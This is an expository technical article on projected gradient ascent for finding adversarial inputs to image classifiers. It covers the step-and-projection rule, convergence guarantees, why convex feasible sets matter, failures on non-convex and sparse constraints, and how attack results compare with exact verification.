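# Projected gradient ascent for adversarial and test inputs: convex domains, differentiable objectives and projection into the sample space

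## How projected gradient ascent searches for a bad input

Projected gradient ascent (PGA) is a constrained optimisation method that searches a set of permitted points for the one with the highest numerical score. People who test machine-learning systems use it to find inputs on which a system does badly. They choose a score that measures failure, define the set of inputs they regard as fair, and run PGA to increase the score within that set. The method is best known for producing adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs, such as photographs, with a change that a person would hardly notice but that makes a classifier get them wrong.

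Write the score as $J(x)$, the objective, and the permitted inputs as $C$, the feasible set. The problem is then

$$\max_{x \in C} J(x).$$

For an image classifier, $x$ is the list of pixel values and $J$ is usually the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The feasible set normally has two parts. The lecture notes *Projected Gradient* (Yu, 2021) combine a limit on how far the image may change with a requirement that every pixel stay between 0 and 1. The pixel range stands in for the sample space, the set of inputs that can actually occur. This set is easy to write down for pixels, but not for loan applications or computer programs.

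### The step and the projection

The gradient $\nabla J(x)$ contains, for each coordinate of the input, the rate at which $J$ changes as that coordinate alone increases. It points in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. For a neural network, one forward and one backward pass compute the whole gradient.

The limit on change is usually a norm ball, which contains every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the starting input. Its shape depends on the distance measure, and ordinary Euclidean distance gives a round ball. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures a change by its largest coordinate, so its ball is a box in which each coordinate can move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others.

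Projection, written $P_C(z)$, takes a point $z$ to the nearest point of $C$ in Euclidean distance and leaves $z$ alone if it already lies in $C$. PGA alternates the two operations:

$$x_{t+1} = P_C\big(x_t + \eta\,\nabla J(x_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives the rule in this form and notes that projecting onto a box takes time proportional to the number of coordinates.

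Projected gradient ascent lets a step leave the feasible set and then projects back, because a method that only shortens its steps to stay inside can get stuck. Yu gives a small counterexample, restated here for ascent. Maximise $-\tfrac12(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ over non-negative pairs that sum to 1. The best pair is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Start at $(1, 0)$, where the gradient is $(-1, 0)$. A step of any length $\eta$ leads to $(1-\eta, 0)$, which no longer sums to 1, so a method that must stay in the set never moves. Projection turns the same step into $(1-\eta/2,\ \eta/2)$, which moves towards the best pair. Ignoring the constraint until the end and projecting once also fails in general, though it works for a concave function of one variable on an interval.

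### Sign steps, and an example by hand

Attacks on image classifiers commonly discard the sizes of the slopes and keep only their signs. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard is

$$x_{t+1} = P_C\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t))\big),$$

with a fixed step $\alpha$. The reason lies in the shape of the box. If every coordinate may move by at most $\alpha$, then the move that raises a linear approximation of $J$ the most is to push each coordinate the full $\alpha$ in its own uphill direction, however gentle the slope. A differently shaped limit would call for a different direction, and *Frame the adversary* (2026) derives its own ascent step in this way, by solving for the steepest direction under the geometry of its perturbation set. A single sign step of length $\varepsilon$ is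 the older fast gradient sign method.

In this example, the objective is $J = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the search starts at $(0.9, 0.5)$. Each coordinate may move by 0.2 and must stay in $[0, 1]$, so $x_1$ can range over $[0.7, 1.0]$ and $x_2$ over $[0.3, 0.7]$. The slopes are 3 and 1 everywhere. Both are positive, so a sign step of 0.15 adds 0.15 to each coordinate.

The first step reaches $(1.05, 0.65)$, which the projection clips to $(1.0, 0.65)$, and $J$ rises from 3.2 to 3.65. The second step reaches $(1.15, 0.80)$, which is clipped to $(1.0, 0.7)$, where $J = 3.7$. The third reaches $(1.15, 0.85)$, which is clipped to $(1.0, 0.7)$ again, so the search stops. This corner is the worst input here because increasing either coordinate raises $J$ and both are at their upper limits. Plain gradient steps with $\eta = 0.05$ end at the same corner but take four steps, because the second coordinate gains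 only 0.05 per step.

### Where it comes from, and why it has two names

The method is much older than neural-network attacks. *Broximal Gradient Descent* (Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li, 2026) traces it to a 1960 paper by J. B. Rosen, while Yu cites Goldstein (1964) and Levitin and Polyak (1966). It came into use for testing neural networks in the late 2010s, mainly through the work of Mądry and colleagues.

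Optimisation textbooks minimise by convention, so Mądry and colleagues described their attack as projected gradient *descent* (PGD) on the negative loss, and the name stuck. The attack still increases the loss $J$, because descending $-J$ produces the same sequence of points as ascending $J$. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) calls the same attack projected gradient ascent. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, keeps the name PGD but describes it as gradient ascent on the loss followed by projection.

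### What the mathematics guarantees

There is a clean theorem for PGA, and it promises less than one might hope. It makes two assumptions. The feasible set $C$ is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points). The objective is $L$-smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change faster than $L$ times the distance moved:

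$$\|\nabla J(x) - \nabla J(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|.$$

Under these conditions, with step size $1/L$, Richtárik and colleagues give a bound which, rewritten for ascent, is

$$\min_{0 \le k \le K-1} \|G(x_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2L\,\big(J^\ast - J(x_0)\big)}{K}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting input, $x_k$ the input after $k$ steps, $K$ the number of steps, and $J^\ast$ the highest value of $J$ anywhere in $C$, so that $J^\ast - J(x_0)$ is the total room to climb. The double bars denote Euclidean length. $G$ is the projected gradient, the move that survives projection divided by the step size:

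$$G(x) = L\,\big(P_C(x + \tfrac{1}{L}\nabla J(x)) - x\big).$$

When a step stays inside $C$, $G$ is the ordinary gradient. At the boundary, projection removes the part of the step that would take the point outside $C$. At the corner $(1.0, 0.7)$ of the worked example, the gradient is $(3, 1)$, but the projected gradient is zero because both components of the step point out of the box. A feasible point with zero projected gradient is a stationary point.

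In the proof, the smoothness of $J$ bounds how far $J$ can fall below its linear approximation over a step, and the convexity of $C$ ensures that the projected step still has an uphill component. Each step therefore raises $J$ by at least $\|G(x_k)\|^2/(2L)$. The total rise over $K$ steps cannot exceed $J^\ast - J(x_0)$, so at least one of the $K$ projected gradients must be small when $K$ is large.

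Halving the bound on the length of $G$ takes four times as many steps. In *Projected Gradient Methods with Momentum*, Lapucci, Liuzzi and colleagues (2026) prove the same rate, on the order of $1/\tau^2$ iterations for a tolerance $\tau$, for a wider family of methods that choose their step lengths as they go. They measure stationarity by how far a trial step moves the point after projection, and show that this distance never decreases as the trial step gets longer. A tolerance therefore means little unless the length of the trial step is also known.

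### A stationary point need not be the worst input

The theorem guarantees a nearly stationary point. If $J$ were concave, meaning that no chord between two points of its graph rises above the graph, the search would also approach the worst input, because a concave objective has no lower peaks on which to get stuck. Yu shows that in this case, with step $1/L$, the gap to the maximum after $K$ steps is at most $L\|x^\ast - x_0\|^2/(2K)$, where $x^\ast$ is a maximiser.

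The loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, is not concave. A one-dimensional example shows how PGA can then miss the maximum. Let $J(x) = x^2 + 0.2x$ on the interval $[-1, 1]$. The interval is convex and the objective is smooth with $L = 2$, so the theorem applies. Starting at $-0.5$ with step $\tfrac12$, PGA moves to $-0.9$, then to $-1$, where it stops with $J = 0.8$. The true maximum is 1.2, at $x = 1$. If PGA starts at exactly $-0.1$, where the gradient is zero, it stays at that point, which is the minimum of $J$ on the interval.

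This difficulty is separate from the problem of a non-convex feasible set. In the example it comes entirely from the shape of $J$, so a better-behaved $C$ would not remove it. The usual remedy is to restart from random points. In the example, a uniformly random start leads to the inferior end 45% of the time, so ten independent starts would all miss the maximum with a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

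For real networks, the evidence that restarts work well is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five examples from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the losses at those peaks were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. A peak reached from far fewer than one start in 100,000 would probably not have shown up.

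The theorem also does not quite describe what attackers run. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The gradient of such a network's output is constant within each region of input space and jumps at the borders, so no finite $L$ bounds its rate of change there. Sign steps of fixed length also fall outside the theorem, and they can keep overshooting the best value. If the objective in the earlier example were $3x_1 - (x_2 - 0.6)^2$, sign steps would move $x_2$ back and forth between 0.5 and 0.65 forever, while a single plain gradient step with step size $1/L$ would reach the best value, 0.6.

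Each point in the search depends only on the one before it, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same cycle indefinitely. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) often found such cycles on real image classifiers, mostly where an image resisted the attack. They stop the search at the first repeated point, which cut computation by up to 96%, depending on the model, without changing the result for any image.

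### Three requirements, and three senses of "needs"

PGA is said to need a convex feasible set, a differentiable objective and a computable projection. "Need" has three different meanings here, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion.

To *run*, the algorithm needs a gradient at each point it visits and a procedure that returns a nearest feasible point, but it does not need convexity. Yu defines projection for any closed, non-empty set. If the set is not convex, some points have several nearest points in the set, and the program has to pick one.

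The convergence guarantee for projected gradient ascent requires a convex set, a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, exact projections, and plain gradient steps that are short enough. Differentiability alone is not enough, and the guarantee does not cover steps that use only the sign of the gradient, even when the other conditions hold.

The guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding strong inputs in practice, so whether a search finds them has to be tested. In tests by Doldo and colleagues on an undefended ImageNet classifier, with each pixel allowed to move by 4/255, sign steps needed a median of only three iterations to cause a mistake. The function $x^2 + 0.2x$ satisfies every condition of the theorem, yet nearly half of all searches finish at the wrong end of its domain. Success in practice depends on whether the gradients lead towards real failures (they can mislead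 even where they exist), whether projection preserves the progress a step has made, and whether gradients and projections can be computed quickly enough to repeat.

Yu points out that projection is itself a constrained minimisation problem, which the method must solve at every iteration, so the computation adds up. According to the textbook appendix *Projected Gradient Methods*, the approach only makes sense when that problem is easy. Durgule's evaluation, which is fairly typical, uses 20 steps, each a quarter of the pixel budget, from each of three random starts. That requires up to 60 projections per image, or 600,000 for a test set of 10,000 images. For defended models, Doldo and colleagues cite an existing recommendation of at least 1,000 iterations.

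### Why images are the easy case

Images nearly meet all three requirements without extra work when each pixel may change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. This limit keeps the image within a box around the original, and valid images lie in the box $[0,1]$ in every coordinate. Two boxes overlap in another box, so the feasible set is convex. Pixel $i$ may lie anywhere between $\max(x_i - \varepsilon, 0)$ and $\min(x_i + \varepsilon, 1)$, where $x_i$ is its original value, and projection clips each pixel to that range. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image, this means clipping 784 numbers. No rules link one pixel to another, so any combination of permitted values is itself an image, apart from the rounding to 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

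The gradient is almost as easy to compute. The attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels using the same software that differentiated it with respect to the weights during training. The loss can have kinks where a ReLU's input is zero, but they seldom stop the search.

The small budget also makes it plausible that the altered image still deserves its original label. If it didn't, the classifier would not be mistaken in rejecting that label. The box is only a proxy for whether the label still applies. Mądry and colleagues chose it as a natural notion of similarity and left better ones to future research.

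### A failed search proves nothing by itself

If PGA returns a feasible input that the system gets wrong, anyone can check it and confirm the failure, but if PGA returns nothing, the search may have missed a bad input. Doldo and colleagues therefore treat the result of an attack as an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a system classifies correctly under every permitted change.

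*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how loose that bound can be. Its verifier encodes each undecided ReLU unit as an on-or-off choice and searches the combinations exhaustively. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example for each image or proves that none exists. On one MNIST network trained for robustness, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, PGD found an error rate under attack of 4.11%, while the exact rate was 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained and tested at a budget of 0.4, PGD found 39.22%, while the exact rate was 48.98%.

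The second gap understates how often PGD failed, because that network misclassified 26.13% of the images without any attack. Among the images it classified correctly but that some permitted change could make it misclassify, PGD failed to find such a change for about 43%.

More steps and more restarts help, but the search can still miss a bad input that exists. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen points and right almost everywhere else nearby. They planted 260 such points, then attacked with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. In 206 cases the attacks found nothing, although the inputs had only 10 to 75 coordinates, far fewer than any real image. In the two networks examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs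 that the network classified correctly, inside boxes that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. These networks were built to defeat the search, so the 206 failures are weak evidence of how often PGA misses in ordinary use. Tjeng and colleagues' figures are a better guide to that.

Proving that no bad input exists requires a verifier, and verifiers have bugs too. Zhou and colleagues ran several verifiers on the planted cases. Three well-established ones, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, certified some boxes as safe even though each contained a known bad input.

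## Why the set of allowed inputs should be convex

Clipping pixels to a box moves each point to the nearest point in the box, and there is always exactly one. Clipping never increases the distance between two points. If the objective is concave, any point at which the search stops is the best in the box. These properties follow from the box's convexity and do not depend on its flat sides, and a set with a dent or a gap can lose all of them.

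### What convexity does for the projection

Suppose a point $z$ had two nearest points $p$ and $q$ in $C$, both at distance $d$. If $C$ is convex, it also contains their midpoint $m$, and

$$\|z-m\|^2 = d^2 - \tfrac14\|p-q\|^2.$$

If a convex set had two points tied for nearest to some input, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be nearer than either, which is a contradiction. In *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*, Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2007) credit the converse to Bunt, who showed in 1932 that if every point of Euclidean space has a unique nearest point in a closed set, that set must be convex. So for any closed set that isn't convex, some point has more than one nearest point in the set.

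The other properties come from a fact about angles. Let $p = P_C(z)$ and let $x$ be any other feasible point. If $C$ is convex, then

$$\langle x - p,\; z - p\rangle \le 0,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, so the lines from $p$ to $x$ and from $p$ to $z$ never meet at an acute angle. Jain and Kar (2017), in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning*, prove this by contradiction. If the angle were acute, a short move from $p$ towards $x$ would lead closer to $z$. Convexity keeps that move inside $C$, so $p$ could not have been the nearest point.

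Now take two points $z$ and $w$ with projections $p$ and $q$. Writing the angle condition once at $p$ and once at $q$ and adding the two gives $\|p-q\|^2 \le \langle p-q,\, z-w\rangle$, and therefore

$$\|p-q\| \le \|z-w\|.$$

Projection onto a convex set is non-expansive, meaning that the projections of two points $z$ and $w$ are never further apart than $z$ and $w$ themselves. If $w$ is already feasible, projection leaves it unchanged, so projecting $z$ never moves it further from any feasible point, including the unknown worst input. Convergence proofs for concave objectives use this property because it ensures that when a gradient step moves closer to the worst input, the projection doesn't undo that progress.

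The angle condition also explains why a stopping point is conclusive when $J$ is concave. If the search stops at $p$, then $p$ is the projection of $p + \eta\nabla J(p)$, and the condition becomes $\langle \nabla J(p),\, x-p\rangle \le 0$ for every feasible $x$. A concave function lies on or below its tangent, so

$$J(x) \le J(p) + \langle \nabla J(p),\, x-p\rangle \le J(p).$$

One gradient at one point has settled a question about the whole set.

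At the search's current point $p$, the Frank–Wolfe gap is the largest value of $\langle \nabla J(p),\, x-p\rangle$ over $x$ in $C$. If $J$ is concave, it can rise by at most this gap. On a box, each coordinate contributes the size of its slope times the distance it can still move uphill. In the earlier example with slopes 3 and 1, the gap at the start was $3 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, exactly the rise from 3.2 to 3.7. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a measure inspired by this gap to judge how well an attack has converged. A network's loss is not concave, so a gap of zero means only that the attack has reached a stationary point.

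### A set with two branches

A small set from Barber and Ha (2017), in *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints*, loses all of these properties:

$$C = \{(x_1, x_2) : x_1 \le 0 \ \text{or}\ x_2 \le 0\}.$$

The plane without the quarter in which both coordinates are positive is an example of a non-convex set. A rule that two amounts cannot both be positive would produce such a set. The projection moves a point in the missing quarter back into the set by changing its smaller coordinate to zero.

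The point $(1, 1)$ has two nearest points, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Points close together on either side of this tie can project to points far apart. For example, $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ are about 0.014 apart, but they project to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are about 1.41 apart, a hundred times the original distance. Projection can also move a point away from a feasible point. Before projection, $(1, 0.99)$ is about 1.00 from $(0, 1)$, and afterwards it is about 1.41 away.

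A linear objective, which is concave and smooth, shows the effect on a search most clearly. Suppose we maximise $J = x_1 + 3x_2$ over the part of $C$ inside $[-2, 2]^2$, starting at $(2, -1)$ with step size 0.1. Each step adds 0.1 to $x_1$ and 0.3 to $x_2$, and the projection then returns $x_1$ to 2. The search climbs to $(2, 0)$, where the next step leads to $(2.1, 0.3)$. The nearest feasible point is $(2, 0)$ again, so the search stops there with $J = 2$, although the best point, $(0, 2)$, has $J = 6$.

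The domain alone causes this failure. The gradient is exact and constant, and the projection always returns a true nearest point. But $(2, 0)$ is a local maximum, because any path to the better branch must first decrease $J$. On a convex set, a linear function cannot have a local maximum that is not global. The Frank–Wolfe gap at $(2, 0)$ is 4, the full difference between the global maximum and the value of $J$ there, although no small feasible move improves $J$.

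Longer steps would let the search escape from $(2, 0)$. With step size 1, the step leads to $(3, 3)$, which is equally far from $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and with any larger step size the projection lands on $(0, 2)$. The step is then more than 3.1 units long in a region 4 units wide. This is harmless with a linear objective, but with a curved one the gradient at the start of such a step may poorly predict the value at the end.

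Restarts also help. With very small steps, a start drawn uniformly from the feasible region leads to $(2, 0)$ about 39% of the time, so a handful of restarts almost always finds $(0, 2)$. The problem gets worse with more such rules. If there are twenty independent pairs of coordinates, each with this rule, and the objective is the sum of their objectives, a random start leads to the right branch in every pair about once in 19,000 tries. The average run still reaches about 89 out of a possible 120, so it finds a bad input, though not the worst.

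We can also enlarge the feasible set to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Here the hull is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. From $(2,0)$ the search can then move along the new edge to $(0,2)$, which belongs to the original set. For a linear objective this always works in principle, because the maximum over the hull is also the maximum over the original set. Other objectives can peak in the added part. The function $-(x_1-1)^2-(x_2-1)^2$ is highest at $(1,1)$, which breaks the rule and is equally close to both branches, so the relaxed solution doesn't help us choose between them.

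### When rounding undoes every step

A yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or 0 has the feasible set $\{0, 1\}$, and projection means rounding, which undoes every step shorter than 0.5. Suppose the feature is 0, the slope of $J$ there is 2 and the step size is 0.1. The step leads to 0.2, which rounds back to 0, and every later iteration repeats this because it starts from the same point with the same slope.

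A longer step can make the search move, but the search then relies on the slope at 0 to predict the value at 1, a full unit away. For $J = x - 1.5x^2$, the slope at 0 is 1, yet $J$ falls from 0 to $-0.5$ at $x = 1$. With step size 1, the search jumps to 1, where the slope is $-2$, then jumps back to 0 and repeats the cycle. For $J = 2x^2 - x$, the slope at 0 is $-1$, so no step size moves the search, although $J(1) = 1$ is better than $J(0) = 0$.

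Image files are also discrete, with 256 brightness levels, but this does not stop attacks on images because the levels are only $1/255$ apart. With a budget of $8/255$ and sign steps a quarter as long, each step covers two levels and would survive rounding. So the ratio of step length to spacing determines whether a discrete set stops the search, and for a yes/no feature that ratio is too small.

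There is a convergence theorem that covers all these sets, and the yes/no feature shows how little it can guarantee. Olikier and Waldspurger (2024), in *Projected gradient descent accumulates at Bouligand stationary points*, allow any non-empty closed feasible set. Their version of the method shortens each trial step until the gain is large enough. Restated for ascent, they prove that if the iterates keep returning ever closer to some point, then $J$ has no uphill slope at that point in any direction tangent to the set. If the gradient is also locally Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate within any bounded region, the limit point $x$ satisfies

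$$x \in P_C\big(x + \alpha\nabla J(x)\big) \quad\text{for some } \alpha > 0.$$

Here $P_C$ is the set of nearest points, since there may be several. Olikier and Waldspurger show that these are the strongest conditions of their kind that every local maximum must meet, so no stronger ones could replace them in the theorem.

On the two-branch set with $J = x_2$, the weaker notion of stationarity in earlier convergence results for the method would count the corner $(0, 0)$ as a possible stopping point, although the search can move straight up from there. The new theorem rules the corner out. On $\{0, 1\}$, however, a step with small enough $\alpha$ always rounds back to where it started, so every point satisfies the condition and the theorem, though still true, excludes nothing.

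Balashov, Polyak and Tremba (2019), in *Gradient projection and conditional gradient methods for constrained nonconvex minimization*, use a fixed step size and proximally smooth sets. If a set is proximally smooth with constant $R$, every point closer to it than $R$ has a unique nearest point in the set, and the projection varies continuously there. For a circle or sphere, $R$ is the radius, since the centre is equally far from every point on it. The search approaches the stationary points if the set is bounded, the slope of $J$ is at most $L_0$, its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the step size is below both $R/L_0$ and $1/L$.

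The limit $R/L_0$ keeps each step shorter than $R$, so no ties arise in the projection. The set $\{0, 1\}$ satisfies the theorem's condition with $R = \tfrac12$, so the theorem permits only steps shorter than 0.5. Rounding undoes exactly these steps, so the search converges only in the sense that it never leaves its starting point.

The sphere is non-convex but easier to handle, because projecting onto it only means dividing a vector by its length, and a series of short steps can reach any point on it. Balashov and colleagues also prove fast convergence to the global optimum when the slope along the surface is steep wherever the objective is far from its best value. They verify a condition of this kind for quadratic objectives on the sphere.

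### Measuring how far a set is from convex

Sets such as the sphere suggest that convexity should be a matter of degree. Barber and Ha measure the departure from it, point by point, with a local concavity coefficient $\gamma_x(C)$. With ordinary Euclidean distance, it is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$\langle y - x,\; z - x\rangle \le \gamma\,\|z-x\|\,\|y-x\|^2$$

for every $y$ in $C$ and every $z$ that projects to $x$. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the angle condition for convex sets. A positive $\gamma$ tolerates some acute angles, but only towards feasible points that are far enough away. Where the projection is discontinuous arbitrarily close to $x$, Barber and Ha set the coefficient to infinity.

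Other ways of relaxing convexity provably give the same number, so a tester who knows it from one of them doesn't need to work out the others. One measures how far the straight segment from $x$ to another feasible point goes outside $C$ as it leaves $x$. Another measures how much the projection can stretch distances, and a third measures how strongly the gradient at a local maximum can still point towards some other feasible point.

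For the two-branch set, the coefficient at $(t, 0)$ with $t > 0$ takes a few lines to find. The points that project to $(t, 0)$ lie directly above it, so the inner product divided by $\|z-x\|$ is just $y_2$, the height of the other feasible point. A feasible point with $y_2 > 0$ must have $y_1 \le 0$, and the closest such points have $y_1 = 0$. The coefficient is therefore the largest value of $y_2/(t^2 + y_2^2)$, which occurs at $y_2 = t$ and equals

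$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2t}.$$

It is $\tfrac14$ at $(2, 0)$ and grows without limit towards the corner, where it is infinite. It is zero wherever a coordinate is negative.

The coefficient accounts exactly for the hundredfold jump. Barber and Ha show that if $z$ and $w$ project to $p$ and $q$, then

$$\big(1 - \gamma_p\|z-p\| - \gamma_q\|w-q\|\big)\,\|p-q\| \le \|z-w\|.$$

For $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$, both coefficients are $\tfrac12$ and both projections cover a distance of 0.99. The bracket equals 0.01, so the projection can stretch the distance between the points by a factor of at most 100, and this pair reaches that limit. If both points were only 0.1 outside the set, the same coefficients would limit the stretch to about 1.11. Short steps therefore keep the search where projection onto a non-convex set behaves almost like projection onto a convex one.

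A set whose coefficient is bounded above is called prox-regular in the older literature. Its reach, $1/(2\gamma)$, is the largest distance within which nearest points are sure to be unique. At $(t, 0)$ the local reach is $t$, the distance at which the tie occurs. The two-branch set as a whole is not prox-regular because of its corner. The set $\{0, 1\}$ is prox-regular with $\gamma = 1$, so prox-regularity controls the projection near the set but does not ensure that the search can get from one part of the set to another.

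### When projected gradient still converges to the best point

For a guarantee about the best point rather than a stationary one, the objective has to make up for the shape of the set. Restated for ascent, Barber and Ha require $J$ to bend downwards between feasible points $x$ and $y$ near the best point $\hat{x}$:

$$J(y) \le J(x) + \langle \nabla J(x),\, y-x\rangle - \frac{\alpha}{2}\|y-x\|^2, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

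For minimisation, the corresponding condition is restricted strong convexity, which applies only between feasible points. The restriction matters in regression with fewer measurements than unknowns, where the fitting error stays constant in some directions. If every such direction changes many unknowns at once, no two solutions with few non-zero entries lie along the same flat direction, so the flat directions do not violate the condition.

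A second constant, $\beta$, limits how sharply $J$ can bend. The search must also start close enough to $\hat{x}$ that, for all feasible $x$ and $x'$ within the starting radius,

$$2\gamma_x(C)\,\|\nabla J(x')\| \le (1-c_0)\,\alpha$$

for some $c_0$ between 0 and 1. With step size $1/\beta$, and leaving aside a slack term for noisy data, each iteration then multiplies the squared distance to $\hat{x}$ by at most $1 - 2c_0\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha = \beta$ and $c_0 = \tfrac12$, the squared distance at least halves every time. Optimisation theory calls this linear convergence, and it is the kind of rate that strongly concave objectives enjoy on convex sets.

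The inequality compares the concavity of the objective with the non-convexity of the set multiplied by the length of the gradient. Maximising $J = -\tfrac12\|x - (1, h)\|^2$ over the two-branch set, starting at $(1, 0)$, shows how tight the condition is. Here $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and the gradient at the starting point has length $h$, so the inequality requires $h < 1$ there. The starting point is optimal when $h = 0.99$, but when $h = 1.01$ the optimum is $(0, 1.01)$ and short steps from $(1, 0)$ still project back to $(1, 0)$.

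Barber and Ha prove that a counterexample of this kind exists at every point where the coefficient is positive and finite. They add that longer steps would sometimes let the search escape, but would be unstable if the objective curves sharply in other directions.

For the linear objective $x_1 + 3x_2$, $\alpha$ is zero, so the objective has no curvature to compensate for the dent. The condition on the starting point doesn't help with a yes/no feature either. If the starting radius includes both 0 and 1, the curvature of $J$ makes the slope at one of them at least $\alpha/2$, and the inequality fails. The radius can therefore include only one of the two values, so a start that meets the condition is already the answer.

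Jain and Kar prove a theorem that does not require a good starting point and assumes nothing about the projection except that it returns a nearest point. The theorem requires $\beta/\alpha$ to be less than 2 over the feasible set. With step size $1/\beta$, each iteration then multiplies the gap to the best value by at most $\beta/\alpha - 1$, so a ratio of 1.5 at least halves the gap. For simplicity, their proof assumes that the gradient is zero at the best point, though they say a longer proof can avoid this. The assumption would fit adversarial inputs poorly, because they usually end up on the boundary of the permitted region, with the loss still rising outwards.

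### Sparse and low-rank sets

Some non-convex sets are easy to project onto, and two common examples are sparse vectors and low-rank matrices. A sparse vector has at most $s$ non-zero entries. For $s = 1$, the set of such vectors is not convex, because it contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but not their average, which has two non-zero entries. The projection keeps the $s$ entries of largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. A matrix has rank at most $r$ if its rows are all weighted sums of the same $r$ vectors. To project onto the set of these matrices, the singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices with non-negative weights, called singular values, and only the $r$ terms with the largest weights are kept.

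A projection that can be computed exactly may still lack the properties of projection onto a convex set. Jain and Kar warn that both of these projections break the angle condition and can move a point farther from other feasible points. With two coordinates and $s = 1$, the sparse set is the two axes, and the projection sends $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ to points far apart, as before.

For matrices of rank at most $r$, Barber and Ha find a coefficient of $1/(2\sigma_r)$, where $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th largest singular value and distance is measured by the sum of singular values. Here $\sigma_r$ plays the role that $t$ played in the two-branch set. The closer it is to zero, the more easily a small change replaces the weakest kept pattern with another. The search can even stop at a matrix that is not a local maximum. In their example, the target is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and $1+\epsilon$,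 the permitted rank is 1, and the search starts at the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0. If its steps are short, the search never leaves this starting matrix, although some rank-1 matrices arbitrarily close to it are nearer to the target.

Adversarial attacks use the sparse set when they limit the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. Suppose only one of two pixels may change, the objective's slopes along them are 1 and 3, and the search has already changed the first pixel by 0.5. A step of size 0.1 brings the changes to 0.6 and 0.3. The projection keeps the 0.6 and resets the second pixel to zero. The same thing happens at every later step, so the search never switches to the second pixel, even though changing it would do more damage. If the search had started from an unchanged image, the first step would have given changes of 0.1 and 0.3, and the projection would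 have kept the second pixel's change.

*Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports this problem in real attacks. The direct version of PGD with a pixel-count limit is very likely to get trapped in local maxima, and networks trained against it remain weak against stronger sparse attacks. The paper attributes the trapping to the non-convex limit. The loss is not concave either, so it may also contribute, but the example above shows that the limit alone can cause trapping. Imposing the limit only at the end does not solve the problem. Two attacks that enforce it loosely, SparseFool and GreedyFool, become much weaker once a projection enforces it strictly.

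The usual convex substitute for a limit on the number of changed values is a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. This makes the projection well-behaved but changes the problem, because, as *Sparse-PGD* notes, a change that meets this limit need not be sparse.

Two other ways around the problem come from statistics, where the objectives are better behaved. Barber and Ha cite work by Jain and others on searches limited to $k$ non-zero entries. It shows that, from any starting point, these searches nearly match the best vector with a much smaller number $k^\star$ of non-zero entries. On a similarly well-behaved objective, an attack allowed to change 100 pixels might be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best change to 10 pixels.

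Instead of imposing a hard limit on sparsity, one can subtract a non-convex sparsity penalty from the objective. As long as $J$ curves downwards more strongly than the subtracted penalty curves upwards, the search does not need a good starting point. A penalty and a constraint that seem interchangeable can therefore differ in how often the search gets stuck.

### What a neural network satisfies

Barber and Ha, and separately Jain and Kar, guarantee that projected gradient ascent finds the best point on a non-convex set only when the objective curves downwards between feasible points. The output of a ReLU network lacks this property because its gradient is constant within each linear region of input space, so it does not curve there. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* notes that the output can still have local maxima.

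The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, is worse in this respect. Within one region it is a convex function of the input, so it bends upwards and the required $\alpha$ has the wrong sign. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues on trained networks are consistent with this. Along the straight line between two peaks that PGD had found, the loss was convex, highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. Peaks of unequal height also break the slope condition of Balashov and colleagues, because the lower peak has no uphill slope even though it is below the best value.

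*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* proves that, with high probability, PGA on a convex set gets close to a local maximum of one kind of non-concave network loss in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The proof covers a two-layer network with smooth units and random weights, a squared-error loss and a small round ball as the feasible set. The gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so the search reaches the surface, which has no saddle points to slow it down.

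The theorem's conditions are severe. The network must be untrained, and its width must grow like $d^{5/2}$ for $d$ inputs. For a 28-by-28 image, that is about 17 million units, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. The theorem proves only that the search can succeed even when the objective is not concave.

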